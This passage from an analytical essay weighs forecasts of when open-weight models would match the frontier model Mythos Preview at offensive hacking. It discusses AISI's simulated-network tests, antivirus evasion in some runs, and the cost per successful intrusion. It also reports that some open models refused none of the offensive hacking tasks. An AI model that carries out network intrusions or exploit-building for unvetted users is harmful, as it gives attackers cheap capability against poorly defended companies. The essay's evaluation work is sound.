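Lower scores are better, and α is the probability that the forecaster leaves for outcomes outside the range. None of the three gave a probability. If all of them meant 80% ranges, α is 0.2 and each month of error adds ten points. Strait then scores 2, Lambert 12 and Mollick about 15. If they meant 50% ranges, each month adds four points, and Mollick's score of about 8 is better than Lambert's 12. Strait comes first either way. One outcome is far too little evidence to rank people as forecasters, but an estimate should come with a probability because the assumed probability can change the order, as it does here for Lambert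 and Mollick.

Newport saw Mythos Preview as an ordinary step forward, which open developers should have matched quickly. The July tests count against this view for exploit-building. Two of that summer's best open models were still far behind at it, although one was only about three months behind in general ability. His view fits the CyberGym results better, since GLM-5.3 passed Mythos Preview's score there in under five months.

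Mollick's estimate missed by one month, but it could still prove right on a stricter test. If the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview at building exploits came out after 7 December, his range would be right for that ability and Strait's would be too early.

Lambert has reviewed his record on harm, but not on timing. In the autumn he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as open weights in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures" and had been available for over a month without much visible damage. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, dated 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and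 expensive change in how companies maintain their software.

His argument has two weak points. First, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index and, by the figures above, on ExploitBench, so it had not crossed the threshold on every measure. Second, the Glasswing partners had been repairing their software for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared. An open release in April would have given attackers a stronger model before any of those repairs, so the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence of what would have happened then.

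### What simulated networks leave out

A simulated network lets a tester watch a whole attack without harming anyone, but it is easier to attack than a well-run company. The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI designed the new networks to be more realistic, and AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro got past their antivirus and other protections in some runs. The new networks still have nobody who notices an intruder and responds, and they have no cloud services, which most real companies use.

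On both Doing Life networks, AISI also planted a route for the attacker to find, which a real company may not have. Zero Energy has no planted route, and K3.1 Pro failed there in all twelve attempts. This suggests that K3.1 Pro could rarely break into such a network, but it doesn't prove that it never could, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail twelve times in a row about 28% of the time.

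Other features of the tests make the danger look smaller than it is. An attacker can try more than ten times and can choose among thousands of companies. Faisal reports that a successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, one success on Doing Life would cost about $140 on average, and one on the advanced version about $420. At those prices, success rates of 30% and 10% give a poorly defended company little protection.

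The comparison also covers only what the models can do, leaving out who can use them. AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards to test it, which an ordinary customer can't do, while K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks as released. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 likewise refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For someone whom Anthropic would never approve, K3.1 Pro is therefore much more useful than an equally capable model they can't use.

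### Why the result may not carry over to other abilities

AISI warned in July against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. Even within hacking, K3.1 Pro's result covers attacks on networks, not building exploits, and a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second. In July, K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts but could not take full control of the target in any ExploitBench task.

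Open-weight models can also catch up quickly in hacking because a program can score the attempts, which is rarely possible for work that requires judgement. Epoch AI tested six models on eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as making graphics, writing short research reports and designing research. Each model had one attempt at each task and about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

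In April, Lambert had expected roughly this pattern, with open models keeping up in narrow fields and falling behind in general usefulness. K3 is a counterexample because it was closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. But its general lag was measured with an index made up mostly of tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI's eleven tasks are closer to the work an employer would want done. Forecasting when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview at office work or research requires a separate test of that work, since the 6.9-month figure from hacking is at best a starting guess.
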